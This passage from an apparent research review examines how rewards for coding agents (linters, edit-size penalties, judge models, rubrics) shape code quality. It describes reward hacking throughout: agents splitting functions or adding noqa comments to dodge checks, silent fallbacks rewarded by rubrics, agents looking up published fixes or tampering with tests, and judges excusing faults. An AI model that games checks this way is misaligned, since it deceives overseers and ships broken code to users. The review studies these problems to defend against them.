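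None of this shows that the linter helped. The researchers compared the trained model with the model before training, and the tests had seven times the linter's weight, so the tests could account for the whole improvement on MBPP. The researchers didn't train a version without the linter term or report how many Ruff warnings the code had before or after training. They also don't list which Ruff rules they used. Ruff has a rule against inline imports, for example, but it would affect the reward only if they had turned it on.

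Other researchers limit a linter's influence by applying it only to some programs. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five rewards, including one based on the linter Pylint's score out of 10. Only programs with valid syntax receive that score, but an empty function has valid syntax, so trivial code can still receive it. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) has a stricter design, which uses the security linter Bandit to lower the reward of programs that pass their tests.

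Kadam reports that a model may end up writing only comments, or nothing at all, if the code isn't required to work. The review also cites a finding that penalties from code analysis, used alone, push small models towards shorter programs. Robeyns and Aitchison's quality-trained models also wrote shorter code on average, which they present as a benefit because it costs less to generate. Most of that code presumably still worked, since two of the three models passed at least as many tests.

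Training on style can reduce correctness even without reinforcement learning. Kadam cites MPCoder, which taught a model to write Java in individual users' styles. The model's style score rose from 46.3 to 66.2, but the share of problems it solved fell from 30.5% to 26.2%.

Companies have begun to use similar penalties. *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes how Cosine trained its coding model, Lumen Outpost, to write more maintainable code. Cosine deducts points for unnecessary branching, duplicated functions, unused code and departures from a project's conventions, and gives credit for small patches and for reusing existing code. It grades each change inside a reconstruction of the surrounding codebase, so the grader can detect duplication that a linter examining one file would miss, such as a second date-reading function written because the agent didn't look for the first.

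Cosine reports one result, that Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher on Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. Cosine calls this an improvement of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. The post is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't give the weights of the penalties or the effect on correctness. It also doesn't compare the model with one trained the same way without penalties, so the improvement could have come from other parts of the training.

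### How much of an edit was unnecessary

To penalise over-editing, a grader needs a measure of how large the edit had to be. This is hard to determine for a real bug, so Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, created bugs for which they already had a smallest known fix. They took 400 Python problems with correct solutions from the benchmark BigCodeBench and used a program to introduce one or two small faults into each solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting a list index by one. They kept only faults that made the tests fail. Undoing the faults repairs the solution, and in half of the problems this changes only one token.

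Their main measure is based on Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. They count tokens of Python code, such as names, operators and brackets, and divide by the length of the longer version. If $C$ is the corrupted function, $G$ the original and $M$ the model's repair, the excess edit is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

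Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one wrong operator. The smallest fix changes one token, which gives a distance of 0.01. A model that also replaces 19 other tokens gets a distance of 0.20, so its excess edit is 0.19. Zhu and colleagues calculate this only for repairs that pass the tests, because otherwise a model could look precise by returning the broken function unchanged.

They also measure added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting. A short edit can make a function harder to follow, which edit distance alone would not show.

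Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess edit was 0.195. These results are for six models without extended reasoning:

| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess edit | Excess edit when told to preserve the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.082 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 0.210 |
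| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 0.285 |

In one case, a function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. It added code to validate inputs, convert types, handle missing values and resample a curve. The one-line correction and GPT-5.4's version passed the same five tests.

Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate in the table and the smallest edits, so a model can repair code well without over-editing. Neither extended reasoning nor larger size reliably reduced over-editing. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models, the excess edit rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

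The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. Over all 50 settings, this instruction reduced the average excess edit from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Many models can therefore make smaller edits but don't do so by default. However, in *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asking GPT-4 for minimal changes lowered its pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0% on bugs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

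Over-editing overlaps with silent fallbacks. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 530 passing repairs with an excess edit of at least 0.5. Of these, 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 63.2% rewrote the computation instead of patching it. Five models mostly agreed on such labels in a sample of 500 repairs.

The researchers also checked whether their measure matches human judgement. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs. In the cases with a clear preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess edit easier to review 94.8% of the time. Added complexity matched their preference in only 72.7%. In a separate check of 100 repairs with large excess edits, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and four were unclear. Penalising excess edits would therefore sometimes punish a reasonable repair just because it differs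 from the original.

These results may exaggerate the problem for coding agents. In the study, a model returns the whole function, so leaving a line alone takes as many tokens as rewriting it slightly. An agent with an editing tool writes more tokens for a larger edit, so a length penalty would discourage large edits. In *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, a Hacker News thread about an earlier account of the work, simonw wrote that he hadn't seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. This is only one user's impression, but it fits the explanation.

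### Training models to make smaller edits

A test-based reward can encourage a model to rewrite code when rewriting is easier than finding the bug. Suppose a model that tries to patch a faulty sorting function finds the fault 70% of the time, but can write a new function correctly 80% of the time. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, rewriting earns 0.1 more on average, with no deduction for replacing working lines.

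Ke and colleagues tested this by training copies of the same model with different rewards. They had the model insert bugs into working programs, then trained it to repair them. One copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B received a reward only for passing the tests. The other also had a penalty for large edits, with the same data, number of training steps and other settings. In this table, a "precise" repair passes the tests and has an edit no larger than the reference fix, counted in lines:

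| Model | Python, passed | Python, precise | Verilog, passed | Verilog, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for tests, with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the test-only reward, the model repaired more programs but made far fewer precise repairs. Changing the reward reversed the decline in precise repairs, so over-editing in this experiment meets the standard for a reward artifact. The model over-edited before training, and the test-only reward made the habit worse.

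The effect varies. In Ke and colleagues' smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, the share of precise Python repairs stayed at about 34% during test-only training while the pass rate rose from 53.8% to 80.5%, so a smaller fraction of its successful repairs were precise. As Zhan and colleagues' held-out results showed, a test-based reward can make edits less precise without making them longer.

Ke and colleagues designed their penalty so that it wouldn't discourage correct repairs:

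$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta P & \text{if the repair passes and at least 80\% of its group passes} \\ 1 & \text{if the repair passes and less of its group does} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

$P$ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when an edit is large compared with the other successful edits in its group. With $\beta = 0.05$, every successful repair earns at least 0.95. The penalty starts only once the model can usually solve the task. This condition made little difference, since a model with the same penalty on every task passed 90.7% of the Python tasks and repaired 81.7% precisely. Increasing $\beta$ to 0.25 lowered those figures to 88.8% and 77.9%.

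A maximum penalty of 0.05 can change a model's behaviour this much because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the penalty when every repair in a group passes.

Zhu and colleagues used a harsher reward to train Qwen3 4B on 4,141 corrupted programs. A repair that passes earns $0.1 - E$, where $E$ is the excess edit, and one that fails earns $-0.2$. A working repair with an excess edit of 0.35 therefore earns $-0.25$, less than a failed one. If a model could fix a bug only by rewriting half the function, it would score higher by returning the broken version.

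This didn't prevent the model from learning to repair code. Zhu and colleagues tested different rewards on types of bugs that hadn't appeared in training:

| Reward | Repairs that passed | Excess edit | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

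The reward for edit size alone worked well because each program in the tasks was correct except for a few small faults, so a program close to the reference was usually right. That would not be true of a request for a new feature.

More surprisingly, the third row shows that rewarding low complexity produced more complex code than leaving complexity out of the reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the score is too coarse for small repairs. Adding a metric to a reward doesn't guarantee that the metric will improve, so the linter results missing from Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues' paper matter.

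Reinforcement learning also generalised better than training the model to imitate minimal repairs. The imitating model repaired 93.2% of programs with familiar types of bugs but only 45.8% with unfamiliar ones. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, fell from 32.6% to 17.7%, while the reinforcement-learning model scored 33.2%. On real Java bugs, the reinforcement-learning model changed 35.3 tokens on average instead of 51.9, with a similar pass rate. But that rate was only about 7%, so this is weak evidence about bugs that professional programmers face.

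### Ways to game the scores

An agent can lower a complexity score by splitting a function into pieces. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, is one more than the number of decisions in a function. Suppose an online shop has a function that uses 12 decisions to calculate a delivery price, so it scores 13, and the grader flags any function that scores above 10. An agent could split it into `price_part_1`, `price_part_2`, `price_part_3` and `price_part_4`, each with three decisions and a score of 4. The warning disappears, but a programmer still has to understand all 12 decisions and now has to jump between four functions to do it.

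Under Robeyns and Aitchison's reward, splitting a function to remove a warning could earn 0.36 if the warning had medium severity and was the only one, more than the 0.3 for passing every test. Their human comparison might have caught such splitting if it was common and annotators disliked it, but they don't report looking for it. A grader could reduce the reward for this trick by also measuring the file's total complexity, but it would need to avoid penalizing splits where the pieces make sense on their own.

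Linter warnings are even easier to avoid, because most linters let programmers turn them off with a comment:

```python
try:
    rate = fetch_rate(currency)
except Exception:  # noqa: BLE001
    rate = 1.0
```

The comment makes Ruff ignore its rule against catching every exception. If the exchange-rate service fails, the shop will still treat 100 yen as 100 dollars. A grader can run Ruff with an option that disregards these comments, but the agent could then write `except (KeyError, ValueError, OSError):`, which satisfies the rule and hides most of the same failures. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues don't report checking for either trick. They could do so by counting suppression comments before and after training and having people read a sample of the code that no longer triggers warnings.

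A penalty on edit size can discourage work that the codebase needs. Suppose the shop calculates sales tax in three places with the same mistake, and a customer reports a wrong invoice. The smallest edit that passes the test corrects only the invoice code. A good programmer would probably move the calculation into one function that all three places use, but that edit could be ten times larger. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026), a programmer complains that Claude Code often acts as if in "close the issue" mode, looking for the smallest patch that passes the tests instead of reconsidering the design. An edit penalty could make this worse. In the Hacker News thread about over-editing, eterm recalled that programmers used to be taught to "refactor as you go" but seldom did.

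Zhu and colleagues exclude refactoring from their study, and Ke and colleagues train and test only on repairs to individual functions or hardware modules. Neither group tested whether its trained model would still make a large edit when one was needed. The two rewards would also score large edits differently. Zhu and colleagues subtract the size of the reference fix, so a large edit gets no extra penalty if the reference is equally large. Ke and colleagues compare a repair with other successful repairs to the same program, so the smallest one always gets the highest reward, even if it leaves two of the three tax calculations wrong.

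The way edit size is measured creates smaller loopholes. Ke and colleagues count changed lines, so an agent could put several changes on one long line. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by counting tokens, but they remove comments first, so an agent could fill a function with pages of reasoning in comments, as Composer 2 did, without increasing its measured edit size. They also found that two other measures of edit size, based on lines and on the structure of the code, ranked their training methods in the same order. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from exploiting the token count, but it doesn't test for missing refactors.

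Developers could add tasks whose reference solution is a refactor, with tests for all three tax calculations. An agent that patched only the invoice would then fail, and the edit penalty would apply only to changes beyond the refactor.

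## Rewards given by judge models and rubrics

Developers also use reward models and judge models as graders because some judgments depend on what the user wanted. For example, a language model that reads the request along with the code can often determine whether a repair should have changed one tax calculation or all three, which a linter can't do. These graders can also teach bad habits. An agent can learn to exploit their mistakes, and a badly worded criterion can reward the wrong code even if the grader applies it perfectly.

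### How a model scores a patch

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model with 30 billion parameters to grade coding agents. They collected complete attempts at programming tasks by Qwen and Claude models, and labelled each one by whether it passed the task's tests. The reward model reads a whole attempt, including the tool calls and their results, and answers YES or NO. If $l_y$ and $l_n$ are the log-probabilities it gives to the two answers, the score is

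$$s = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + e^{l_n}}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance that the attempt solved the task. Reading whole attempts requires a lot of memory. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts, so the researchers raised the limit to 256,000.

A prompted judge doesn't need thousands of labelled attempts, but it does need criteria. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore each repository and write them. The criteria cover whether the edit is small and in the right place, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating (such as weakening the tests), and whether the code should run properly. Each has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. A judge model then marks each criterion as met ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$), and the score is the weighted share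 that the patch meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raghavendra and colleagues show their judge only the issue, the rubric and the final patch. They leave out the agent's reasoning because earlier research found that it can sway a grader. This means an agent can't get a silent fallback accepted by confidently explaining why it is safe. But the judge also can't see how the agent worked, so it can't penalise looping or needless searches. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a judge that doesn't see the rubric weights either, so that they can't influence its verdicts.

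In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) grade the agent's process with a judge that sees the full history and the correct patch. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the judge picks one using four equally weighted criteria, such as how much useful information the action should produce. The researchers kept only the attempts that ended by passing the tests and fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to imitate 500 of them, without reinforcement learning. The model solved 42.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 36.6% for a model fine-tuned on attempts selected by tests alone.

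Their judge also favoured commands that changed directory and searched in one line over commands that only changed directory. This resembles the terminal habit of Composer 2 and SWE-1.6 Preview. Combining the steps saves turns, and the agent in this study had no separate search tool it could have used instead. In a harness with good search tools, the same criterion might teach an agent to avoid them.

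### Combining the grade with the tests

Let $T$ be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and let $J$ be the judge's grade, from 0 to 1. Developers can add the two with a weight $w$:

$$R = wT + (1-w)J$$

If $w$ is more than a half, every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one. The judge's grade still affects how failing attempts rank against each other, so an agent that can't yet solve a task can learn from the grade, though it may learn only to make broken code look better.

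Developers can instead use the tests as a gate, with $R = TJ$. A failing attempt then earns no reward, whatever score the judge gives it, so the agent learns nothing from a task on which all its attempts fail. The benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) also uses some rubric items as gates. To pass one of its test-writing tasks, an agent must meet every mandatory criterion and pass two other checks.

Shum and colleagues add the reward model's score to the test result:

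| Outcome of the attempt | Reward | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | $1 + s$ | 1 to 2 |
| Finishes without solving it | $s$ | 0 to 1 |
| Doesn't finish | $-0.5 + s$ | −0.5 to 0.5 |

An attempt that passes the tests never scores below one that fails.

The weights inside a rubric also matter. *Orchard* (2026), which describes an open-source system for training agents, includes a seven-item rubric for software tasks. Six of the items carry 0.85 of the weight and grade how well the agent tested its own work. The seventh carries the remaining 0.15 and grades whether the final patch is minimal and fixes the root cause. An agent that covers up a bug but tests the cover-up thoroughly could therefore lose little of the reward that comes from the rubric. The plotted scores for both kinds of item rose during training, but a judge model assigned them, so they don't establish that the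 code improved.

### What a scorer needs for reinforcement learning

Developers often evaluate a reward model by having it choose the best of several attempts at each task. Shum and colleagues found that this test can fail to show how well the model will work as a reward in training. Two early reward models raised the solve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points when they chose among attempts. When used as rewards, one supported steady improvement and the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

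The researchers attribute the collapse to two weaknesses in the worse model. It was less able to separate good attempts from bad ones, with an AUC 0.095 lower than the other model's. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one. The worse model's scores were also about three times as badly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the attempts that score 0.9 are correct. Choosing the best attempt only requires a good one to score highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

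Their AUC pools attempts from all 500 benchmark tasks, so a reward model could raise it partly by recognising which tasks are easy. Recognising easy tasks wouldn't help in group-relative training, which compares attempts at the same task. An AUC calculated separately for each task would be a better guide.

With the finished SWE-RM added to the tests, the trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The agent tried each task once, so the gain of 3 points is about 15 tasks and could be partly luck. However, the combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks:

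| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM on its own was about as good as tests on these benchmarks. It produced faster progress early in training but weaker results later, which the researchers think is due to errors in its scores.

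None of these benchmarks measures code quality, and SWE-RM's training labels came from tests, so they gave it no direct information about quality either. SWE-RM could even strengthen a habit that the tests reward. In the earlier database example, code with a silent fallback passed 94% of the time and plain code 90%. If a perfectly calibrated reward model could distinguish the two only by the fallback, it would score them 0.94 and 0.90. In a group where every attempt passes, a test-only reward would give the fallback no advantage, but the combined reward would still favour it by 0.04. Nobody appears to have checked whether SWE-RM does this.

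### A rubric that rewards hiding errors

A rubric can cause the same problem more directly. Suppose an online shop needs a function that gets a delivery price from a courier's service. One rollout writes this:

```python
def delivery_price(order):
    try:
        return courier.quote(order.postcode, order.weight)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

Another rollout writes only the line that requests the quote, so any error reaches the checkout page, which can ask the customer to try again later. The tests use valid postcodes and a working service, and both versions pass. The reward gives 0.6 for passing the tests and 0.2 for each of two criteria that a judge marks:

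| Criterion | Weight | Returns 0 when the courier fails | Lets the error surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Handles errors | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Readable | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.8** |

The judge has applied the rubric as written. The first version handles errors, but it gives every customer free delivery whenever the courier's service is down. In a group with two rollouts of each kind, the advantages are +0.1 for the fallback and −0.1 for the better code. GRPO would magnify these to +1 and −1 by dividing them by the standard deviation.

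Using the tests as a gate wouldn't help, because both versions pass. The developers need to change the criterion, for example to "errors reach the caller unless the task says otherwise":

| Criterion | Weight | Returns 0 when the courier fails | Lets the error surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors reach the caller unless the task says otherwise | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Readable | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
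| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **1.0** |

The exception at the end of the criterion allows legitimate defaults. If the shop's owner had asked for a flat rate of £5 during outages, code that charged £5 would also meet the criterion.

The new wording also specifies what the judge should look for. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) similarly advises against using vague criteria such as "thoroughness" and "best practice" in rubrics for coding agents unless the rubric defines the evidence for them. Xiaomi and Cognition already use rubrics that discourage needless fallbacks or try-catch blocks.

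Rewording helps only as far as the judge can apply the new criterion. Suppose the judge detects a hidden error with probability $p$ and wrongly faults the better code with probability $q$. The better code then earns $0.2(p-q)$ more on average. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.1$, its lead is 0.12, compared with 0.2 with a perfect judge. If the judge is given only the patch, it may miss an error hidden outside it, for instance if `courier.quote` itself returns 0 when the service is down.

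An agent could also learn to satisfy the new criterion with pointless code, such as by catching every exception and immediately raising it again. The readability criterion might discourage this, but Kadam notes that judge models have a length bias, which could distort their readability scores. A test that disconnects the courier's service and requires an error would be harder to game.

### What judges miss when they read code

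Judge models tend to prefer code that looks careful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that they give too much credit for conventional names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. In one example, a judge model gave a package 4 out of 5 and a person gave it 2. A handler that returns 0 is an example of such code, because it looks responsible and does harm only when something fails.

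A judge model can approve code that can't run. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, asked a 72-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to 421 Python problems without running them. One of the models that wrote the solutions produced invalid Python in 66.9% of its attempts, usually because of a mismatched closing bracket. The judge approved 60.6% of these invalid solutions, compared with 83.4% of the valid ones from the same model.

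That model was trained with a judge's grades as its reward, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that it learned to fool judges. In an earlier run, the same released model produced invalid code only 0.42% of the time, and in the later run, a model trained on test results failed in the same way. Fetanat couldn't identify the cause. Still, the approval rates show how weakly a judge that only reads code might discourage a serious fault. A developer can avoid this particular fault by running a syntax check first.

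Judges also find real problems that tests miss. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on their rubrics. The criticism was useful in 54% of the rubric failures, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were unhelpful, for example because the rubric demanded one particular fix. If developers used these scores as a reward, nearly half of those deductions would push the agent away from acceptable code. GPT-5 both graded the patches and decided which criticisms were useful, so human reviewers might divide them differently.

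### Four rewards that Qwen tried

*The Verification Horizon* compares judges with other rewards for coding agents. The Qwen team wants a reward that is practical to use at scale, reflects what the user wants, and remains reliable when a model is trained to maximise it. The paper argues that most existing methods meet only two of these requirements.

| Reward | Used for | Main strength | Main problem |
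|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Repairs to existing projects | Cheap and repeatable | Agents look up the published fix or tamper with the tests |
| Judge with a rubric | Web pages | Covers appearance and layout | Agents write longer code to impress a judge that reads it |
| Users' reactions | Everyday programming | Come from the person who wanted the work | Clear praise is rare |
| Agent that inspects the whole project | New programs built from a specification | Can check features that have no tests | The inspecting agent may skip running the code or excuse its faults |

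For tests, the team measured which kinds of cheating went with success. Its model solved 60.0% of training attempts overall. In the 4.3% of attempts where the model retrieved an existing solution, it solved 72.3%. Attempts that searched the repository's history were much more common, at 21.1%, but succeeded only 56.6% of the time, after the team had removed later commits from that history. A test-based reward would probably have reinforced the lookups but not the history searches. (Training compares attempts at the same task, and these figures mix tasks of different difficulty.)

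The team then added a monitor that reads the agent's commands and penalises suspicious ones. A reviewing agent looks for new tricks after each stretch of training and adds them to the monitor's list. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The same monitor counted the cheating, so the figures can't include tricks that it fails to recognise.

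The team's rubrics for web pages averaged 26 items. A judge using them ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of that gap. Reinforcement learning depends on comparisons between individual outputs, so a judge that ranks models well may still be a poor reward, much as Shum and colleagues found for reward models.

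The team avoided the problem of ever longer stylesheets and scripts by using an interactive judge. A model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a program carries them out in a browser, and the judge grades what happened. Scores on held-out tasks were also higher than with the judges given only code and screenshots. When the team instead used this judge to choose the best of four outputs for fine-tuning, the model's score on a test graded by people rose from 78 to 84. This judge could still miss a silent fallback if none of the planned clicks causes a failure.

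Training on users' reactions requires no rubric. The team used a model to label more than 500,000 exchanges between its company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of users' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. A model trained towards the work users liked and away from the work they disliked scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation of the same data. But users can react only to what they notice. The engineer who asked for `delivery_price` might move on to the next request and not discover the free deliveries until a month later.

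An agent that graded whole projects was sometimes too generous. It fixed bugs in the code before grading it, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. The team revised the agent's instructions several times, and the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A further revision, which added more rules and prohibited commands, lowered the share to 59.6%. A long list of precise criteria can therefore make a judge worse, which limits how far developers can go in banning bad habits by name.

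### Experiments on policies that exploit rubrics

The longer stylesheets and scripts are the clearest example of a policy exploiting a judge that scores code. But the most detailed experiments come from medicine, science and instruction following, where researchers have compared the judge used for training with stronger judges as training progressed.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three rejected it. With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong marks rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't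 rise.

The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A coding rubric might ask for code that "logs the error and reports it to the caller". If judges of code make the same mistake, they would often give full credit to a fallback that logs a warning and returns 0.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. With the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or being correct. The criterion "handles errors" also rewards inclusion, since an agent can meet it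 by adding a handler. It is easier to list things that good code contains than all the ways extra code can do harm.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. In instruction following, it began to exploit the bias for particular words at about step 116 and the bias for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, those words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared more often in bad answers. The researchers think a policy learns to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature already correlates with success.

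By this account, an agent would easily find exception handlers, because good programs often contain them and a fallback can itself help code pass its tests. A judge's slight preference for handlers might therefore affect an agent early in training. Nobody appears to have tested this with code, although Wang and colleagues' method would suit such a test well. Researchers could add a small bonus for every handler and track the number of silent fallbacks during training.

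### Remedies

Using a stronger judge reduces exploitation but costs more. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that letting a small judge reason before it grades also helps. Policies trained with the reasoning judges received higher peak scores from a stronger judge, and their scores later fell less, though they still fell. These experiments were also outside coding.

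Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the judge and vary the rubric. At each training step, they ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria for each prompt, so that no single trick always pays. All the answers to the same prompt face the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. These are its average scores late in training for their largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

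| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were ignored, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

Dropout wouldn't fix the delivery rubric, even if that rubric were part of a longer list. The fallback scores higher than the better code when "handles errors" counts and ties with it otherwise, so dropping the criterion half the time only slows the spread of the habit. Dropout is more useful against tricks that satisfy a sensible criterion with little effort.

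Developers have to find and rewrite any criterion that rewards the wrong thing. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes doing this before reinforcement learning starts. For a coding rubric, developers could write pairs of solutions that differ only in a known bad habit, and check that the solution without the habit always scores higher. The delivery example is one such pair, and scoring it would have exposed the faulty criterion without any training.

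Several judges can catch one another's random mistakes, but they may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, though of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Adding a second judge of code probably wouldn't help much if both score code too highly for having exception handlers. A judge that runs the code would add information that neither has.

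Developers also need a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward, so that they can stop training when it begins to fall. Human graders are the best check on judges' shared preferences, as long as they see how the code behaves. Programmers who only read the two versions of `delivery_price` might prefer the one with the handler, as a judge model might. If the developers disconnect the courier's service first, the graders will see one checkout page show an error and the other offer free delivery.

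## Measuring sloppy code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks score an agent's patch only by running tests, so a careful repair and a sloppy one get the same score if both pass. SlopCodeBench, FrontierCode and SWE Atlas, all released in 2026, also grade the quality of the code. These benchmarks can show that one model writes worse code than another, but developers have to measure code quality during training to find out whether a reward is responsible.

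### SlopCodeBench: agents that extend their own code

Badly designed code often does little harm until someone has to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) therefore has an agent write a program and then extend it several times. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text, and later specifications add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. For each extension, the agent gets the new specification and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design, and it never sees the tests.

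The benchmark has two measures of quality. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overloaded functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $CC$ is its cyclomatic complexity and $SLOC$ its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose an online shop's program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one 20, so erosion is 0.5. An agent then adds gift vouchers, which need ten more decisions. If it puts them all in the large function, which grows to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.64. If it writes two new functions with complexity 6 and 25 lines each, erosion falls to 0.43.

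Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Orlanski and colleagues later enlarged the benchmark, and the results changed somewhat:

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 20 | 36 |
| Stages | 93 | 196 |
| Agent runs in which erosion rose | 80% | 77% |
| Agent runs in which verbosity rose | 89.8% | 75.5% |
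| Human projects in which erosion rose | 55% | 53% |
| Human projects in which verbosity rose | 67% | 68% |

In the first version, none of the 11 models completed a whole problem, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed every test at only 17.2% of the stages. In a problem about digital circuits, the main function it wrote grew from 84 lines to 1,099 over eight stages, and the function's complexity rose from 29 to 285. Nine commands each had a nearly identical copy of the code for reading options.

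The first version also compared agents' code with 48 human-written Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in agents' code and 0.31 in the human projects, while verbosity averaged 0.33 in agents' code and 0.15 in the human projects. The verbosity gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote their 137 pattern rules to catch waste in agents' code, and human programmers may have wasteful habits that no rule covers. Duplicated lines, which don't depend on those rules, made up 8% of agents' code and 6% of human code.

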